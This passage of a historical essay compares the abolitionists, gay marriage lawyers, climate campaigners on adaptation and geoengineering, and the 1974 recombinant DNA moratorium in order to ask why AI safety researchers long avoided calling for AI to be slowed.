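The men of 1787 had reasoned carefully, but many of their successors kept following a similar plan for years after its main prediction, that ending the slave trade would make slavery decline, had failed. According to the National Library of Scotland's *Women & the Anti-slavery Movement*, support for immediate abolition revived once it was clear that the 1807 Act would not have this effect, but did not become solid until the 1830s. The Women's Print History Project reports that in 1830 Heyrick and the Female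 Society of Birmingham threatened to withdraw their funds unless the national Anti-Slavery Society demanded immediate abolition. Women's associations supplied more than a fifth of the donations to central funds, which helped to settle the argument, and the society gave way that May.

### Marriage cases that the lawyers turned down

American gay rights organisations had two different reasons to avoid the subject of marriage. Some lawyers wanted the right to marry but thought it far too early to sue, because losing would set a precedent against later cases. Others did not want marriage as a goal at all, because it would benefit only couples who wished to marry and do nothing about other kinds of discrimination.

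Both groups had considered same-sex marriage. In the autumn of 1985, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) assigned an intern to research the legal prospects of same-sex couples, as Issenberg describes in *The ACLU's Long Fight For Marriage Equality*. He calls the ACLU the first major organisation to explore the question seriously. Until then, individual couples had gone to court without a legal strategy or any institution behind them. Lambda Legal, the country's best-known gay rights law group, did not treat the subject as taboo either. In 1989 its executive director, Thomas Stoddard, and its legal director, Paula Ettelbrick, published opposing essays in the same magazine. Stoddard argued for seeking the right to marry, and Ettelbrick argued against it.

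The major organisations still suppressed marriage cases they considered premature, according to *Legal entrepreneurship and the evolution of multidimensional advocacy in social movements* (Bailey, Collins and colleagues, 2024). Queer Histories of Hawaiʻi's *Baehr v. Lewin* reports that when couples in Hawaii asked for help with such a case, the local ACLU and later Lambda declined. Dan Foley, a civil rights lawyer and former legal director of the Hawaii ACLU, took it in March 1991. Two years later, Hawaii's highest court became the first state high court to rule that refusing to let same-sex couples marry was a form of discrimination.

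One Lambda lawyer, Evan Wolfson, had wanted to fight for marriage all along. By 1994 he was co-counsel in the Hawaii case, which Lambda had turned down. That year, while holding a senior job at Lambda, he published *Crossing the Threshold* in a law journal and argued against the lesbian and gay colleagues who objected to pursuing marriage. He described them as a small but influential group. Few people at AI companies or safety organisations were publishing anything comparable about slowing AI in 2017.

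Foley's decision is also a real example of the situation that Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas describe in the abstract. Several well-informed groups had declined to act, and one lawyer went ahead. At first the cautious lawyers seemed right to worry. In 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which barred federal recognition of same-sex marriages, and according to Lambda Legal's *Baehr v. Miike*, Congress named the Hawaii lawsuit as its motive. In 1998 Hawaii's voters amended the state constitution so that the legislature could keep marriage for opposite-sex couples. But Lambda also credits the case with starting a national coalition for marriage, and in 2015 the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide.

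It is hard to say whether Foley should have waited. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, whom Bailey and colleagues quote, concluded that the cause would have done better if activists had never sued or had lost. He thought the lawsuits provoked a backlash from politicians and the public that courts were too weak to overcome. He wrote this between 2006 and 2008, and the victory in 2015 doesn't refute it, because the movement might have won sooner without the backlash. Other scholars reply that he misdescribed the lawyers' work, which never relied on lawsuits alone but also included lobbying legislatures, building coalitions and trying to change public opinion. Wolfson later founded the organisation Freedom to Marry to coordinate that kind of work, in effect keeping the bold demand while accepting part of his cautious colleagues' case against isolated lawsuits.

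Winning showed that marriage was an achievable demand, but it did not answer the objection of people who had never wanted marriage to be the goal. They had feared that the campaign would favour relatively privileged members of the community and push aside more radical aims, and Bailey and colleagues think Wolfson's campaign did both.

### Adapting to climate change, and cooling the planet

Climate campaigners came closer to having a taboo. In the 1980s, policymakers considered adapting to a changing climate, through measures such as sea walls and better drainage, an important option. For most of the next two decades, supporters of cutting emissions found the idea hard to accept, according to *Climate change 2007: Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a commentary in *Nature* by Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007). In 1992 Al Gore called adaptation a "kind of laziness". Richard Klein, a climate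 specialist in Stockholm, recalled in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation* that nobody talked about adaptation, that people thought it meant giving up on cutting emissions, and that it was "politically incorrect".

Campaigners avoided discussing adaptation because they feared that if people believed they could adapt, they might stop supporting emissions cuts. Gore later told The Economist that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention", as Pielke reported in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*. Surveys could have tested this claim about public opinion, but Gore presented it as a moral failing. When he changed his mind, he said that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. This was a good reason to support adaptation, but it had been just as good in 1992, and it did not address his earlier fear that adaptation would weaken efforts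 on prevention.

People who brought up adaptation risked being associated with those who denied climate change. In *LA Times on Adaptation* (2008), Pielke recalled calling himself and like-minded scholars "nonskeptical heretics". They accepted the mainstream science but rejected widely held assumptions about policy, including that support for adaptation must weaken support for emissions cuts. He was one of the dissenters, so his description of the taboo has the same weakness as those by lc and Grace. Klein's memory and Gore's change of mind give it some independent support.

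The avoidance affected policy as well as conversation. Pielke and colleagues cited an estimate that the population at risk from malaria would double by 2080 without climate change, while climate change would add at most 7 per cent. In the Philippines, officials had begun to plan for a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year but overlooked groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. Reducing emissions would do little about either problem.

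Pielke also had an explanation for the neglect of adaptation that did not depend on anyone's discomfort. In *Misdefining "climate change"* (2005) he argued that the United Nations climate convention counted only the changes people cause by emitting greenhouse gases, which biased policy against adaptation. Under that definition, adaptation is only an expense caused by failing to cut emissions. The convention's funding rules added to the bias by favouring projects with global benefits, whereas a sea wall protects only the people behind it. The convention mentions adaptation several times, so officials could have discussed it freely and still neglected it. AI safety researchers might similarly have neglected slowing AI because they assumed that nobody could change its speed.

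Pielke and colleagues thought the taboo was failing because past emissions had made some climate change unavoidable, more people were living in the path of disasters, and poor countries were demanding help. Scientists had known for years that some climate change was unavoidable and that a storm like Hurricane Katrina would eventually devastate New Orleans. The main changes were that disasters had become more visible and that the people most at risk, who had little reason to protect the campaigners' strategy, had begun to speak for themselves.

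Solar geoengineering provoked stronger resistance. In August 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay in *Climatic Change* about cooling the Earth by putting sulphur into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, as large volcanic eruptions do. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko had suggested the idea in the 1970s. Crutzen said he would much rather see emissions fall, but he thought efforts to reduce them had failed so badly that scientists should study the alternative.

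Several scientists tried to prevent the essay's publication. Ralph Cicerone, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the same issue that opposition had continued even after peer review, for reasons that were sincere but not wholly scientific. As with adaptation, opponents feared that talk of a technical remedy would weaken support for cutting emissions. They objected to the discussion itself, as one would expect of people protecting a taboo, but they could say what harm they expected it to do.

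Crutzen's reputation made the subject respectable, and the surge of papers that AI Impacts described soon followed. Scientists then discussed cooling the planet for years without anyone starting to do it. That should have reassured anyone who avoided talking about an AI slowdown because they were unsure it was wise. It is less clear whether the discussion weakened support for cutting emissions, as some had feared. Researchers began testing this properly only after Crutzen's essay, with mixed results.

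### Biologists who asked their own field to stop

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment in 1971 after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. At a scientific conference in 1973, a large majority voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about such dangers, and a much narrower majority voted to publish the letter.

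In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading researchers went further, publishing letters in *Science* and *Nature* that asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining bacterial DNA to genes from animal viruses. They also urged scientists to think carefully before combining animal and bacterial DNA, but did not ask for limits on most other work in the field. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About seven months later, scientists met at Asilomar, California, and replaced most of the halt with safety rules that were stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous.

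Scientists who disagreed did so openly. At Asilomar, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that recommendations could become rigid regulations. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the halt and later said he regretted signing, but neither he nor Lederberg became an outcast.

The halt also had some of the effects that people in AI safety feared from a campaign. Once biologists had told the public that their work might be dangerous, they could not control what politicians did about it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress later proposed laws to regulate the field, none of which passed. The experiments turned out to be much safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and the government gradually relaxed its rules.

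This example is strong evidence that scientists don't always treat a request to slow their field as an attack. But the request came from the field's own leaders. An equivalent in 2016 would have been a letter from the heads of research at DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook, not one from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The biologists also had an easier task because they could name the risky experiments, only a few laboratories could perform them, and public agencies paid for most of the work. Genentech, the first company to build a large business on the technique, did not yet exist.

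People in AI safety knew this history. The Future of Life Institute held its 2017 conference at Asilomar too, but the resulting principles did not include a call to postpone any work. The participants may have thought that no AI experiment of the time was dangerous enough to justify a halt, which was reasonable given the systems they had. They could still have named the kinds of system that would justify one.

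### Choosing cases by how they ended

Nearly everyone now agrees with Heyrick on slavery and Wolfson on marriage, which makes their movements tempting comparisons. Elmore also used gay marriage to explain how people forget their old opinions. The movements people remember best are often the ones that won, so a list of famous examples will make boldness look wiser than it was. Suppose a hundred movements each held back a radical demand, and making it openly would have helped only 20 of them. If historians remember 18 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80, then speaking sooner would have helped in 69 per cent of the remembered cases (18 of 26), compared with 20 per cent of all cases.

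Some radical demands went badly. The Anti-Saloon League, the most effective American campaign against alcohol, campaigned for local bans for years before calling for a national one in 1913. It won the national ban, but the United States repealed Prohibition in 1933 after thirteen years of smuggling and organised crime. Britain's Labour Party fought the 1983 election on a promise to give up nuclear weapons whether or not other countries did, and won its lowest share of the vote since 1918. The promise was only one possible cause, because the party had also split and the government had recently won the Falklands War, but Labour dropped it within a few years. Taken alone, these two cases would suggest that every movement should be careful about making radical demands.

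Even where radicals won, it is hard to know how much their demand contributed. In the three years between the Anti-Slavery Society's change of position and the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833, enslaved people in Jamaica staged a huge revolt and Parliament reformed its own elections, both of which made abolition more likely. The Act also fell short of what Heyrick had asked for. It made most of the people it freed keep working for their former owners for several years, and it compensated the owners.

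In 1974, biologists asked for a short halt to a narrow set of recombinant DNA experiments, at a time when nobody knew the risk. They were mostly wrong about the danger, and the halt delayed their work by a few months, yet many people still admire the way they handled it. Whether they chose well depends on what they could have known at the time, and the same is true of AI safety researchers in 2017. Whether AI turns out to be catastrophic or safe won't show whether those researchers kept quiet out of fear or because they had thought the question through.

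### Which case AI safety most resembles

| Case | Discussion inside the movement | Record of a decision | Treatment of dissenters | What ended the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | A committee meeting on the question | Clear, with reasons | Sharp became chairman; Wilberforce shunned Heyrick's supporters | A failed forecast, then pressure from donors |
| Same-sex marriage | Research and open debate | Partial; published arguments on both sides | Groups refused cases but argued with Wolfson in print | An outside lawyer's success in court |
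| Climate adaptation | Common in the 1980s, then rare | No known decision; a widely repeated reason | Suspicion that they were sceptics or had given up | Disasters and demands from poor countries |
| Solar geoengineering | A few studies over several decades | No known decision | Attempts to stop publication | An essay by an eminent scientist |
| Recombinant DNA | Debates and votes at conferences | Clear, in published letters | Open argument | Little silence to end |
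| Slowing AI | Some private talk and a few early texts | No known decision; scattered reasons | Mostly counter-arguments, with some discomfort | Prominent speakers and new AI systems |

The abolition committee and the gay rights lawyers followed strategies they could explain. Climate campaigners came closer to enforcing a taboo, especially over geoengineering. The biologists' example shows that a scientific field can quickly begin to discuss restraint once respected members raise it.

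The AI safety community most resembles the climate campaigners who avoided discussing adaptation. For years, both groups kept quiet partly because of a plausible but untested fear that speaking out would damage the work they cared about most. Some shared assumptions also made slowing AI or adapting to climate change seem pointless before anyone had to feel uncomfortable about raising it. Most of what people eventually said could have been said long before.

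The resemblance is closer after 2015 than before. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, and Sotala and Yampolskiy had written down reasons, much as Clarkson did, and the climate movement had discussed adaptation in the 1980s before it stopped doing so. In each case, later members may have inherited a conclusion that their predecessors had examined more carefully than they did.

The comparison with adaptation fails in one important way. Climate campaigners avoided discussing adaptation because it seemed too timid, and praising sea walls sounded like giving up. AI safety researchers avoided calling for a slowdown because it seemed too aggressive and would have started a fight, often with their friends or employers. Also, no one as prominent as Gore is known to have denounced the idea of slowing AI in moral terms during those years. When people raised it in 2016 and 2022, others mostly responded with arguments.

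The comparison with the abolitionist committee of 1787 is flattering to AI safety. The committee avoided its boldest demand, but it still asked Parliament to outlaw the slave trade, which was large and profitable, and Clarkson wondered as he rode into Bristol whether he would get out alive. An equally cautious AI safety movement might have campaigned for a law against only the most dangerous kinds of AI. In 2015, the AI safety community asked for more research instead. But unlike the abolitionists, it had no committee that could vote on its behalf, so the lack of a recorded decision is less suspicious in its case.

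Like the national gay rights groups, AI safety organisations worried that one impatient person could damage everyone's prospects. The gay rights groups' lawyers had better grounds for worry, since many had seen courts rule against gay people and knew the harm a bad precedent could do. No one had yet tried a public campaign to slow AI, so its likely effects were mostly guesswork. The lawyers could also expect another chance if they lost. Wolfson's campaign for same-sex marriage survived the Defense of Marriage Act and won 19 years later, whereas someone who expected AGI by 2030 could not count on having 19 years to recover from a mistake, whether it was speaking too early or waiting too long.

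Abolitionists could be patient at less personal risk than many AI safety researchers. Wilberforce and his colleagues were free throughout their campaign, and its caution harmed the people who remained enslaved, of whom there were still roughly 800,000 in Britain's colonies when the 1833 Act took effect. AI safety researchers who expected a catastrophe thought it would kill them and their families too. Indifference to other people's suffering therefore can't explain why those researchers were content to wait, though it might help to explain why some abolitionists were.
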